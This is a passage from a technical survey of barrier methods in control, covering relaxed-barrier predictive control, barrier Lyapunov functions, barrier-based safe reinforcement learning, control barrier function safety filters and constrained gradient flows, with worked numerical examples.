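Relaxation makes stability easier to prove. Because the relaxed barrier's curvature never exceeds 1/δ², a single quadratic can lie above it everywhere, not just near the target. The terminal cost can then account for the cost of the extra step from any state, so the designer no longer needs a terminal set. Feller and Ebenbauer prove that such a controller brings the system to its target from any starting state, for any δ. They also describe two other designs with the same property. One uses a strict barrier only for the terminal set, and the other calculates the terminal cost from a fixed sequence of inputs that would bring the system to rest.

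In one of their simulations, the cart started at −1.75 metres, moving at 1 metre per second towards the limit at −2. Since its acceleration could not exceed 1, it needed almost half a metre to stop, so no controller could have respected all the limits. The relaxed controllers still brought it to the target, whereas a strict barrier would have been undefined from the first step.

The proof of convergence from any state assumes, however, that the machine can carry out whatever input the controller computes. If the limits on acceleration are relaxed, the plan can include more acceleration than the motor can deliver. If the motor delivers its maximum instead, the proof no longer applies. Feller and Ebenbauer suggest using a separate δ for each constraint, so that the barrier can enforce such physical limits more strongly than the others.

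They also derive a bound on the largest violation, which an engineer can compute before the machine starts.

1. The best plan's cost J falls at every step by at least the stage cost of that step. The stage costs over the entire future therefore add up to at most J(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.
2. The part of this total that does not come from barriers cannot be less than J_free(x₀), the lowest cost of bringing the system to rest if there were no limits at all.
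3. All future barrier terms together therefore add up to at most α = J(x₀) − J_free(x₀). None of them is negative, thanks to recentring, so no single barrier value can exceed α/η.
4. A violation large enough to push the barrier above α/η can therefore never occur.

For the cart's speed limit of 0.8, with η = 0.01 and an assumed α = 0.1, Feller and Ebenbauer's formula gives the following bounds, which show the effect of δ.

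| δ | Largest possible violation of the speed limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | none |

The violation disappears because the barrier's value at the limit rises as δ falls and eventually exceeds α/η. The excess cost α can depend on δ, but Feller and Ebenbauer show that it stays bounded for any start from which a strictly feasible plan exists. In their design without a terminal set, that plan must also bring the system to rest at the target within N steps. They conclude that for any closed and bounded set of such starts, a small enough δ guarantees that the system never violates a limit. Starts closer to the edge of the feasible region may need a much smaller δ.

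This result is more useful as a theoretical justification than as a recipe. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.000001, Feller and Ebenbauer could guarantee strict constraint satisfaction only from small regions of starting states, which for two of the designs were too small to plot. At these values, the barrier's curvature can reach ten billion. When they allowed violations of up to 0.001, the regions were much larger. An engineer who needs a hard limit of 0.8 could therefore set the controller's limit to 0.799, recompute the bound and accept small violations of the tighter limit.

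The bound is also conservative. In the simulations, trajectories often respected the limits with δ much larger than the theory required. Feller and Ebenbauer report good behaviour with η and δ around 0.01, and behaviour close to that of conventional predictive control with both around 0.0001.

Disturbances can invalidate the bound on violations, which relies on J falling at every step. If a gust raises J, the bound computed at the start no longer holds. The controller still works, because a relaxed barrier gives it a cost function to minimise wherever the gust pushes the cart. In the designs that converge from any state, the state also stays bounded and returns to the target if the disturbances have finite total energy.

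### Acting before the solver has finished

The results so far assume that the solver finds the best plan in time. Feller and Ebenbauer (2016), in *A stabilizing iteration scheme for model predictive control*, drop this assumption for linear systems. Their controller works on the next plan while the machine carries out the current input, and stops computing when time runs out. Each cycle has four stages.

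1. The controller applies the first input of its current plan and predicts the state that will result.
2. It shifts the plan forward by one step and fills the gap at the end with an input from a fixed feedback rule.
3. It improves the shifted plan with as many optimiser steps as time allows, even if that is only one.
4. At the next sampling instant, it applies the first input of the improved plan, whether or not the plan is optimal.

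Shifting the plan lowers its cost by at least the stage cost of the time step just taken. Every optimiser step then lowers the cost further, because the method shortens any step that would not. The controller can therefore stop after any optimiser step, and the machine will still converge to its target. The number of optimiser steps can change from one sampling instant to the next, for instance when other software needs the processor. This guarantee covers only convergence, so an input that the controller applies after stopping early may still violate a limit.

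That violation is also bounded. The bound has the same form as before, except that the cost of the current plan, optimal or not, replaces the cost of the best plan. At every sampling instant, the current plan's cost falls by at least as much as the proof requires, so the bound never rises. It reaches zero after a finite number of steps, and from then on the machine satisfies every limit. Before then, the violation can rise and fall, but it stays below the bound.

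To rule out violations from the beginning, the controller needs a small δ. Feller and Ebenbauer's proof also requires the first plan to lie within a distance δ of the best one, so a smaller δ requires a more accurate first plan. A controller that later takes only one optimiser step per instant may therefore have to solve its first problem almost completely, for example while the machine is still at rest.

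They tested the method on a similar cart with a horizon of 30 steps and η = δ = 0.001. With one Newton step per sampling instant, the cart behaved almost as well as with a fully optimised plan. From one starting point, it satisfied the limits almost exactly even though the first plan was far from optimal. Methods that only approximate the curvature tended to need five to ten steps to satisfy the limits equally well. Plain gradient descent did little better than shifting the plan without improving it, because of the ill-conditioning described in the previous section. Here η/δ² is 1,000, so the barrier is far more sharply curved than the rest of the cost.

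### A walking robot and a drone among obstacles

Engineers have applied relaxed barriers to robots with nonlinear dynamics, where Feller and Ebenbauer's proofs do not hold. Ruben Grandia and colleagues, in *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019), used one on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A foot slips if the sideways force on it is too large compared with the force pressing it into the ground. The forces that don't cause slipping form a cone, and the relaxed barrier penalizes plans whose forces leave it.

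The robot's computer could not replan fast enough to correct every small disturbance, so the planner produced feedback gains as well as inputs. A gain determines how much the robot changes its input when the measured state differs from the planned one. Between plans, a large gain could push a foot's force out of the cone even if the planned force lay inside it.

The barrier reduces this risk through its curvature, because the gain in this family of planners is inversely proportional to the curvature of the cost with respect to the input. Suppose the cost's curvature is 1 without the barrier, and η = 0.01. At a margin of 0.1, the barrier adds η/0.1² = 1, which halves the gain. At a margin of 0.01, it adds 100, which cuts the gain to about 1% of its original size. Grandia and colleagues confirmed that their gains shrank near the edge of the cone, and they demonstrated the controller on the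 real robot in a dynamic walk. A relaxed barrier's curvature stops growing once the margin falls below δ, so the gains become small but never reach zero.

Obstacles make the planning problem non-convex, because a drone can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, but a path halfway between the two hits it. A solver that follows slopes and curvatures can therefore get stuck before finding a good path. Aoyama, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pure Sampling*, combine such a solver with random exploration. At the start of each planning cycle, they perturb the inputs at random, with larger changes in directions where the cost is flatter, and then run several ordinary optimiser steps. The perturbed path often passes through an obstacle, where a strict barrier would be undefined, so the method uses a relaxed barrier.

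Aoyama and colleagues found that exploring too often was counterproductive, because the optimiser needed several steps in a row to bring the plan back within the limits. They also acknowledge that a small δ makes the penalty steep and the solver numerically sensitive near obstacles. They chose the barrier over augmented Lagrangian methods, which don't need such steep penalties, because it quickly steers early plans away from obstacles.

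Exploration greatly improved results in simulation. With a horizon of 70 steps, a simulated drone reached its target without a violation in 3% of runs using the ordinary solver, and in 84 to 91% using the three versions with exploration. In one set of 160 runs with a simulated car, the most elaborate version reached the target 150 times but broke a constraint in 19 of those runs. The average violation was small, at 0.00024, and it stayed below 0.0003 in this version's other tests. The ordinary solver averaged 0.077 in one drone test, and the simplest version with exploration averaged more than 0.01 in two tests. A rival family of planners, which gives almost no weight to any sampled path that hits an obstacle, had no violations in its successful runs, but it reached the target only 46 to 78% of the time in the same car test.

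Aoyama and colleagues then flew a real drone among virtual obstacles, replanning ten times a second. With the ordinary solver, the drone reached its target without a collision in one of nine flights and collided in five. With the most elaborate version, it succeeded in ten of twelve flights and collided in one. Across all four planners, the drone collided in 11 of 41 flights.

All four planners used a relaxed barrier, so the differences between them reflect exploration rather than the barrier. The experiment did not test a strict barrier. Some collisions may also have happened because the update rate was slow or because the onboard flight controller did not follow the planned positions accurately. The relaxed barrier kept the cost defined after each collision, so the controller could continue planning. In 10 of the 11 flights with a collision, the drone still reached its target, but only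 because the obstacles were not physically there.

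## From 2009: barrier terms in controllers that adapt or learn

A predictive controller plans with a model that may contain parameters unknown in advance, such as the slope of a track or the grip of a tyre. An adaptive controller estimates these parameters while the machine runs, and a reinforcement learner changes its whole policy. Both act on the machine before their parameters are right. To keep the state within its limits during this period, engineers have mainly put barriers in the function used to prove stability, the coordinates that describe the state, or the cost that the learner minimises.

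### Barrier Lyapunov functions

Suppose the cart from the previous section should hold a speed of 0.5 metres per second and never exceed 0.8. Its tracking error e is its speed minus 0.5, so keeping the size of e below k = 0.3 keeps the speed between 0.2 and 0.8. The track's unknown slope adds a constant acceleration θ, and the motor adds an acceleration u, so e changes at the rate u + θ.

A standard adaptive controller applies u = −ce − θ̂, where θ̂ is its current estimate of θ and c is a positive gain. To prove stability, engineers usually add ½e² to a term for the estimation error and show that the sum never grows. This also bounds the tracking error e, but the bound depends on how wrong the first estimate was and can be larger than k.

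In 2009, Keng Peng Tee, Shuzhi Sam Ge and Eng Hock Tay published a design that replaces ½e² with a **barrier Lyapunov function**,

½ log(k²/(k² − e²)).

It is zero when the error is zero and grows without bound as the error approaches k or −k. For the cart, the argument has four steps.

1. Let V be the barrier function plus (θ − θ̂)²/(2r), where r > 0 sets the speed of adaptation.
2. The barrier function changes at the rate e(u + θ)/(k² − e²). With the controller above, this equals −ce²/(k² − e²) + (θ − θ̂)e/(k² − e²).
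3. The second part contains the unknown θ. The designer cancels it by changing θ̂ at the rate re/(k² − e²), which requires only the measured error. V then changes at the rate −ce²/(k² − e²), which is never positive.
4. V therefore never exceeds its starting value V₀, and neither does the barrier function. Rearranging gives |e| ≤ k√(1 − exp(−2V₀)), which is less than k however large V₀ is.

The estimate θ̂ may be wrong throughout. If the cart starts at 0.3 metres per second with r = 1 and an estimate that is off by 0.5, the error cannot exceed 0.226, whereas the ordinary proof with ½e² gives a limit of 0.54. If the estimate is off by 1.5, the barrier limit is 0.291 and the ordinary limit is 1.51.

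The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics except for the value of θ, that measurements are exact, that adjustment is continuous and that the motor can deliver any u. These assumptions matter most near the limit. At an error of 0.29, θ̂ changes by about 49 per second, and a computer that updates the input every 0.1 seconds could overshoot badly. If the slope changes once, V rises once and the error still stays below k, but continual changes can keep raising V, which shrinks the guaranteed margin towards zero.

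### Barrier state transformations

Instead of changing the proof, an engineer can change the coordinates. If a state z must stay between a lower limit a < 0 and an upper limit b > 0, a **barrier state transformation** replaces it with

y = log[(b/|a|) × (z − a)/(b − z)].

This new state is zero when z is zero, and goes to minus infinity as z approaches a and to plus infinity as z approaches b. For the cart's speed limits of −0.8 and 0.8, a speed of 0.4 becomes 1.1, a speed of 0.79 becomes 5.1 and a speed of 0.799 becomes 7.4. Every finite y corresponds to a speed within the limits, so proving that y stays finite also proves safety.

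An ordinary adaptive controller or reinforcement learner can then work with y, which has no limits. Yongliang Yang and colleagues combined the two in 2019 in a method they called safety-aware reinforcement learning.

The transformation doesn't enforce anything by itself. If an untrained policy accelerates the cart at 0.5 regardless of y, the cart reaches its speed limit after 1.6 seconds and y becomes infinite. The proofs therefore depend on knowledge of how inputs affect the state. They typically assume dynamics of the form ż = f(z) + g(z)u, where ż is the rate of change of z, g is known, and f is either known or known up to constants that the learner estimates. Many also assume that the starting parameters already keep y bounded, which amounts to assuming a safe initial policy.

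The transformation also amplifies measurement errors. A speed error of 0.001 changes y by 0.0025 when the cart is at rest, but by about 0.1 at a speed of 0.79. Obstacles are a more basic problem, because a floor with a pillar in it has a hole, and no smooth, reversible mapping can turn a region with a hole into a whole plane.

### Barriers inside an actor-critic learner

An actor-critic learner trains two functions together. The critic estimates the future cost from each state, and the actor is the policy, which the learner adjusts to reduce the critic's estimate. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) is organised around where Lyapunov and barrier functions enter the learning process, which can be through the reward, the critic, the training losses or a filter on each action, among other places.

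In *Robust Learning-Based Predictive Control for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) put barriers in several of these places. Their controller plans over a short horizon, as in predictive control, but trains an actor and a critic on the predicted states instead of solving an optimisation problem. It first learns a model of the system from data. For an oscillator with position x₁ and speed x₂, it adds the features x₁² and x₁²x₂ to the state and fits a linear rule that predicts all four quantities.

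The reconstructed cost of a plan is

Σ [state cost + input cost + ηB(state) + ηB(input)] + terminal cost + ηB_f(last state),

where B is a recentred, relaxed barrier and B_f is a recentred barrier for the terminal set. The critic learns the slope of this cost with respect to the state, so the barrier's slope is part of its training target. Its training loss contains another barrier, which keeps the estimated slopes within a range calculated from the permitted states. The actor's loss has a barrier on the inputs.

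But these barriers are weak. The experiments used η = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, so with the quadratic extension from the previous section, the weighted barrier has a slope of only 0.02 at the limit, whereas the cost in the toy problem pulled towards the limit with a slope of 2. The safety proof relies mainly on three other elements.

- **Tightened limits.** The planner uses stricter limits than the real ones. The difference covers the largest gap that can open between the real state and the predicted one.
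- **Room at the end of the plan.** The actor's errors add up over the horizon, so the planner aims for a smaller region inside the terminal set. If the set extends to 1 and the planner aims for 0.5, the accumulated error may be at most 0.5.
- **A backup plan.** If a newly learned plan is unsafe or costs more than the previous one, the controller extends the previous plan by one step, as in the proof of recursive feasibility.

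If the machine starts with one safe plan, the backup plan keeps it safe even if all later learning fails. But the proof assumes that the model's and the actor's errors never exceed certain bounds. Zhang and colleagues propose checking this by counting how often errors exceed the bounds in n samples. With probability at least 1 − p, the true rate is at most the observed rate plus √(log(2/p)/(2n)).

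For the oscillator, they collected 400,000 samples. Even if no error in that many independent samples exceeded its bound, the formula with p = 0.01 would still allow a true rate of excessive errors of 0.26%. At 40 control steps per second, that is about one every ten seconds. If a proof needs every error to stay within its bound, sampling can therefore only indicate how often the proof applies, not guarantee that it always does.

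Data collection was not safe at every step either. The samples came from random inputs, and Zhang and colleagues then removed the samples that violated the limits. On a real machine, those violations would already have happened.

In simulation, the controller succeeded in all 50 trials from each set of starting states. An actor-critic learner without constraint handling succeeded in 9 of 50 trials from one starting state and 5 of 50 from ten different starting states. When the task was to balance an inverted pendulum on a moving car, the controller succeeded in all 50 trials and the learner in 2 of 50. Fifty successes are limited evidence, because the same formula with n = 50 allows a failure rate of up to 23%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the oscillator from a position of 2.4, close to its limit of 2.5, but with a velocity of −2, so it was already moving away from the limit.

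The speed advantage is clearer. On the oscillator, each decision took 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 0.128 seconds for a conventional robust predictive controller, which exceeded the 0.025 seconds available. The total cost was about the same in the first run and 28% lower by the fifth. None of these tests removed only the barriers, so they don't show how much the barriers contributed.

### Limits that change while the vehicle drives

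A car's permitted space changes as other vehicles move. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a learner for this case in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*. Its cost again adds ηB(state) and ηB(input) at every step, but B now uses the limits that apply at that step.

They argue that adding a barrier to the cost is not enough. Between two measurements, a vehicle can move from a place where the barrier is small to one where it is very large, and the jump in cost can make the networks' parameters diverge. When they trained two standard learners with the same barrier cost, neither converged after several attempts.

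Their remedy is to build the barrier into both networks. The critic's estimate is a weighted sum of ordinary features and the barrier itself, so the features don't have to reproduce a steep curve. The actor's input is

u = v + ρ∇B(v) + K∇B(x),

where v is an ordinary learned input, x is the state, and ρ and K are learned weights. Near the limits, the last two terms can act like forces that push the vehicle away. Nothing in the formula fixes the signs of ρ and K, so the direction of the push depends on what the learner has learned.

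The learner also uses a model to predict the next ten steps under the future limits, and it doesn't adopt a new policy that looks worse than the current one. The method works only if every permitted state has an input that leads to a permitted state at the next step. This assumption fails if a pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the optimal policy is safe if η is small enough, but the suboptimality bound they cite is for strict barriers, and theirs is relaxed. With δ fixed, reducing η weakens a relaxed barrier. Their robot simulation used an η of 0.001 and a δ of 0.05. With those values and a quadratic extension, the toy machine would run at 1.82, far above its limit of 1. A vehicle's cost function may push it towards its limits much less strongly, but their argument does not establish that a small η makes the policy safe.

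To allow for model error, they shrink the limits by (Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1) times the largest one-step error, where j is the number of steps ahead and L is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If L = 1.1 and the one-step error is 0.01, the limits shrink by 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty. Their robustness theorem lets j go to infinity, so it gives a finite bound only if L is below 1. They suggest reducing L with additional feedback or a different way of measuring distance.

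Their theorem about the networks covers only fixed limits. It shows that the errors in the actor and critic eventually become bounded, and that they vanish if the networks can represent the optimal functions exactly. It doesn't show that the state stays within its limits in the meantime. Kushwaha and Biron list a closely related open question: whether Lyapunov guarantees remain valid when a network only approximates the function the proof requires.

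Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark in which a vehicle must reach a target without hitting obstacles. They compared it with constrained policy optimisation, which limits each policy update, and with two common learners that use Lagrange multipliers.

| Method | Collisions, random obstacles | Collisions, obstacles in the way | Target reached, obstacles in the way |
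|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 10% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Two Lagrangian learners | 9.5% | 80–83.5% | 16.5–20% |
| Barrier learner, no online prediction | 2.5–3% | 23% | 77% |
| Barrier learner with online prediction | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |

Without online prediction, the vehicle still collided many times despite the barrier structure. Zhang and colleagues explain that some obstacles appeared where the vehicle could not physically avoid them, and that their estimate of the model error was inaccurate, so the conditions of the robustness theorem did not hold. Prediction eliminated the collisions, but the vehicle never reached its target in 40.5% of the harder runs. The comparison also favours the barrier learner because it had a model of the vehicle's motion, while the other learners relied on experience alone.

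These tests excluded Yang's transformation method because a reversible barrier for an obstacle is hard to find. On two simpler systems, both methods were safe in every trial with fixed limits. When the limits suddenly tightened, the barrier learner remained safe in every trial, while Yang's method was safe in at most 95% of trials on one system and 50% on the other. In the first of these tests, the published settings reset the state to −0.65 just as the lower limit moved to −0.5, which put the state outside the limit. The transformation is undefined there, but a relaxed barrier is finite. The barrier learner's perfect score evidently doesn't count the moment of the reset as a violation.

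On a real wheeled robot, the learned policy overtook a slower vehicle in all three test settings. Three predictive controllers avoided the vehicle but failed to overtake it in one setting. The predictive controllers took 94 to 140 milliseconds per decision on average, against a limit of 100, while the learned policy took 0.04. An electric car also used the method to avoid obstacles while its policy was still changing, although Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs they made.

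### Imitating a barrier-smoothed controller

If solving each planning problem takes too long, an engineer can also train a network to copy a predictive controller's decisions. This is imitation learning, and its main difficulty is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the machine to a state that the training examples don't cover, where the network may make a larger mistake.

Hard limits make a predictive controller difficult for a neural network to imitate. For a linear system with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the best input is a different linear function of the state in each of many regions, with kinks where the regions meet. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control*, give an example with only two state variables and 261 regions. If the network misses a kink, the system can become unstable.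 They therefore replace the limits with a recentred logarithmic barrier, which rounds the kinks, and train the network to imitate the resulting controller.

The benefit follows from an earlier theorem about imitation. Let G be the most that the machine's state can deviate per unit of error in the input, and let C be the most that the controller's slope can change per unit of state. If the copying error is at most 1/(16G²C), and the copy also matches the controller's slope closely enough, the machine's distance from the original path never exceeds 8G times the copying error. This holds with high probability over the starting states, provided that the original controller and the copy are both smooth and the original is stable. A smaller C allows a larger copying error, so the network needs fewer examples.

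The cart's acceleration limit of 1 shows how η affects C. Let w be the acceleration that the controller would choose if there were no limit. With the limit, the exact controller applies w up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher, so its slope drops abruptly from 1 to 0. Minimising ½(u − w)² − η log(1 − u) instead gives

u = ½[1 + w − √((1 − w)² + 4η)].

This function follows the exact controller closely when w is far from 1 and bends smoothly near w = 1. Its error is largest at w = 1, where it equals √η. Its slope also changes fastest there, at a rate of 1/(4√η). If w changes by one unit per unit of state and G = 2, the theorem allows the following errors.

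| η | Largest error of the smoothed controller | C | Permitted copying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00625 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.000625 |

A larger η gives a controller that is easier to copy but less accurate. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that over a whole plan, too, the smoothed inputs differ from the exact ones by at most a constant times √η. Reducing η a hundredfold therefore shrinks this bound only tenfold, although it shrinks the bound mη on the cost a hundredfold.

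No smoothing method can avoid the trade-off entirely, because any smooth function that stays within a small distance of a kink must bend at a rate inversely proportional to that distance. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, show that barrier smoothing achieves the best possible trade-off along at least one direction of the plan. The alternative, averaging the exact controller's decisions over random changes to the state, is equally good in theory, but the average can violate state limits or lose the original controller's stability, and computing it requires solving many planning problems for each example.

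A close copy of a safe controller can still violate safety limits. With η = 0.01 and w = 3, the smoothed controller stays 0.005 below the acceleration limit, which is less than the permitted copying error of 0.00625. An engineer can cap the motor's input but can't cap position or speed in the same way. With G = 2, that copying error allows the state to deviate by up to 0.1, so the original path needs a margin of more than 0.1 from every state limit.

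## From 2014: constraining each step with control barrier functions

A **control barrier function** turns a limit on the state, such as a cart's position, into a limit on the input, which an engineer can enforce directly. Unlike the barriers in the previous sections, it adds no term to the objective function.

The function h assigns a number to every state, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. At every moment, the controller may only use inputs for which

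dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case, α(h) is a positive constant α times h. The state may then approach its limit, but only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance.

Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada published the method in 2014, using adaptive cruise control as their example. Their original function went to infinity at the safety limit, as a logarithmic barrier does, which partly explains the shared name. Most later work uses h itself. Some authors make h negative in safe states, which reverses the inequality.

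### Why h stays non-negative

Suppose dh/dt ≥ −αh at all times. The derivative of e^{αt}h is e^{αt}(dh/dt + αh), which is then never negative. So e^{αt}h never falls below its starting value, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}.

If h starts positive, it stays positive. If it starts negative, the violation shrinks towards zero.

If a controller sets the speed v of a vehicle at distance d from a wall, we can choose h = d. Since d falls at the rate v, the condition is v ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. If the driver asks for a constant 2 metres per second, the vehicle keeps that speed until it is 2 metres from the wall. The limit then slows it so that the distance shrinks exponentially, reaching 0.1 metres after another three seconds but never reaching zero.

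With several inputs, a small optimisation problem replaces the simple cap. If the state z changes at the rate f(z) + g(z)u, then dh/dt is linear in the input u. The controller looks for a u that satisfies the condition and the motor's limits and is as close as possible to the proposed input. This is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve small ones quickly. Engineers call this a **safety filter** because the proposed input can come from any source, including an untrained neural network.

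### How a filter differs from a cost barrier

Suppose the wall is a loading dock and the vehicle should get as close as possible. A controller that minimises d² − η log d with η = 0.1 stops 22 centimetres short. The filter doesn't have this bias, so the vehicle keeps getting closer to the dock the longer it runs.

A logarithmic barrier also has some slope at any distance from the limit, whereas the filter changes only inputs that violate the condition. How early the filter acts depends on α. With α = 0.1, it would limit the vehicle to 1 metre per second at a distance of 10 metres.

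The filter corrects only the present input, so if a pillar stands directly between a vehicle and its goal, the vehicle can get stuck in front of the pillar. A predictive controller with a cost barrier may get stuck too, but it compares whole paths.

It also needs a model for the whole planning horizon, while the filter needs only a model of how the present input changes h. That model has to be accurate. If the vehicle rolls 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded, it reaches the wall still moving at 0.1 metres per second, because the filter limits the commanded speed to zero there. An engineer can restore the guarantee by subtracting a known bound on this error from the permitted speed.

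### When no input satisfies the condition

A real driver controls the acceleration a, which doesn't appear in the rate of change of d. For such cases, *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2023) uses a higher-order barrier, which applies the same condition twice. With both constants equal to 1, the first application requires d − v to stay non-negative, and the second requires a ≤ d − 2v.

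At 5 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, the vehicle must therefore brake at 3 metres per second squared. If its brakes can deliver only 2, it cannot meet this version of the condition, and the quadratic program has no solution. The vehicle could still stop before the wall, since braking at 2 takes 4 metres. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

A better choice is h = d − v²/(2b), which accounts for the braking distance, where b is the strongest braking available. The condition becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1), which never requires more than full braking while h is non-negative. In the same situation, with b = 2 and α = 1, it requires braking at 1.5. A suitable h is easy to find for a vehicle on a straight road, but usually not for a robot with many joints or a car that has to steer around corners.

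Xiao and colleagues learn the missing condition from examples. They sample states around each type of obstacle, check whether the quadratic program has a solution there and for some steps afterwards, and train a classifier to separate the states that pass from those that fail. The classifier's boundary becomes another barrier in the program. They assume that the obstacles' shapes are known in advance, but not their positions. The result can be no more reliable than the classifier.

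Another common remedy is to add a slack variable, which allows violations of the condition but penalizes them in the objective. A solution then always exists, but the limit is no longer strict.

### Filters while a policy is learning

Kushwaha and Biron distinguish three ways of using barriers in reinforcement learning. The first uses a barrier term to change the reward or cost that the policy learns from, which discourages violations but does not prevent them, particularly early in training. The second uses the barrier condition as an execution-time filter that corrects each action before the machine carries it out. The third uses the condition to constrain policy updates, often through Lagrange multipliers, and many of these methods enforce safety only on average.

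Before the policy has learned anything, only the filter can keep the machine safe. In 2019, Richard Cheng and colleagues combined filters with standard learning algorithms and tested them on a pendulum and a simulated line of cars. One version of their method adds the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's proposal before filtering it again. If the policy keeps proposing 2 metres per second near the wall and the earlier corrections subtract 1.5, the new proposal is 0.5, which is already close to safe. According to Kushwaha and Biron, this also guides exploration and makes learning more efficient.

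The protection depends on having a valid h, a sufficiently accurate model and a quadratic program with a solution at every step. Many designs estimate the unknown part of the dynamics during training, for example with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error band around each prediction. The guarantee holds only when the true dynamics lie within that band. Early in training the band is wide, so the filter permits little movement, which limits what the learner can find out.

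Filtering also complicates learning. For example, the policy might propose 2 metres per second and the filter might reduce it to 0.5. If the learner credits the outcome to the original proposal, it mistakes the result of driving at 0.5 for the result of driving at 2.

### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter replaces the hand-made h with a plan. It searches for a sequence of inputs that respects every limit and ends in a known safe set, with the first input as close as possible to the proposed one. The safe set can be small, because the filter accepts any state from which a plan can reach it. If the model is exact, a feasible plan at one step guarantees a feasible plan at the next, by the recursive feasibility argument from predictive control.

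An unexpected gust can still leave the filter without a feasible plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery problem that always has a solution. The solution is the plan that obeys the input limits and has the smallest weighted total violation of the state limits. The filter then chooses the input closest to the proposed one, allowing only the violations in that plan.

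The cart from the earlier sections had a speed limit of 0.8 and could slow down by 0.2 per step. After a gust pushes it to 1.01, full braking lowers its speed to 0.81 and then 0.61. It exceeds the limit by 0.21 and then 0.01, so the total violation is 0.22. Counted from the second step onward, the total is 0.01, and from the third it is zero.

Permitting violations doesn't by itself guarantee this steady fall. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee it by tightening the state limits slightly at each later step of the plan and constraining the last state with a control barrier function. They prove that the smallest total violation is then itself a control barrier function, and that the state returns to the region where the original filter works. The machine may be outside its limits until then, and another disturbance can delay its return.

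### Judging a state and an action together

In discrete time, a filter has to predict the next state for each candidate input and evaluate h there. If h is a neural network, the search for the closest safe input is usually non-convex and can be too slow. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) replaces h with a function Q(z, u) that scores the state and the input together. With the sign convention used above, every state in the safe set must have at least one input with Q ≥ 0, and any such input must lead to another state in the set.

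One suitable Q is the smallest margin on the future path if the machine applies u now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The earlier vehicle is 5 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If it brakes now, it stops with 1 metre to spare, so Q = 1. If it coasts for 0.3 seconds first, it needs 5.2 metres to stop, so Q = −0.2 and the filter rejects coasting.

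The designer chooses the form of Q, so it can be a simple quadratic in u even if it depends on the state in a complicated way. The filter then solves a convex problem. He et al. tighten the limits during training so that small learning errors don't make the filter unsafe. They mostly assume a known model and state that they are concerned with safety after learning, not during exploration.

A follow-up, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), learns Q from recorded transitions alone, so the filter needs no model. If the method learns from an expert controller and the learning error is bounded, it is guaranteed to keep the system within its limits. A second version uses reinforcement learning instead of an expert and has no such guarantee, because its errors may be unbounded. The transitions can come from random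 inputs, so collecting them on a real machine may be unsafe.

### An experiment with a learned barrier

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested in simulation a learner that starts without a model or a barrier. A laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. The learner trains a set of networks to predict motion and another network to serve as the barrier h. Its planner discards any sequence of actions that fails a test designed to keep the expected h at each step at or above 95% of its previous value. If five attempts find no acceptable sequence, the planner ignores the task and maximises the predicted safety margin.

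They tried three simulated vehicles on two tasks, following a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. For each method and task, they trained five policies and ran each for 200 episodes.

| Method | Episodes without a violation, range over six tasks | Goal reached, range over three vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with learned barrier | 100% | 98–100% |
| Planner with a penalty for predicted unsafe states | 89.5–100% | 77.4–99.5% |
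| Lagrangian learner | 84.8–100% | 3.4–99.3% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 94.7–100% | 0.3–100% |
| Constrained update projection | 76.6–91% | 4.5–98% |

The comparison with the other planner is the most informative because that planner also learns a model and uses the scanner's labels. It had no violations in five of the six tasks, so planning probably accounts for much of the advantage over the other learners. On the circle task with the simplest vehicle, where both planners were always safe, the barrier reduced the reward by about 6%.

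These figures describe trained policies. Early in training, the planner sometimes found no acceptable plan and had to switch to recovery, and Kaypak and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred then. Their theoretical bounds are also much weaker than the results. In an example episode of 1,000 steps, an existing bound on the probability of leaving the safe set stayed close to one. Their own bound was close to zero for a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near the walls for horizons of 40 and 50 steps.

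### The same filter for an optimiser

An optimisation algorithm also moves through a space with limits, so a filter can correct its direction in the same way. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, treat the decision x as the state of a system and its velocity as the input. Gradient descent proposes the velocity −∇f₀(x), where f₀ is the cost. Their **safe gradient flow** uses the closest velocity w that satisfies

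∇f_i(x)ᵀw ≤ −αf_i(x)

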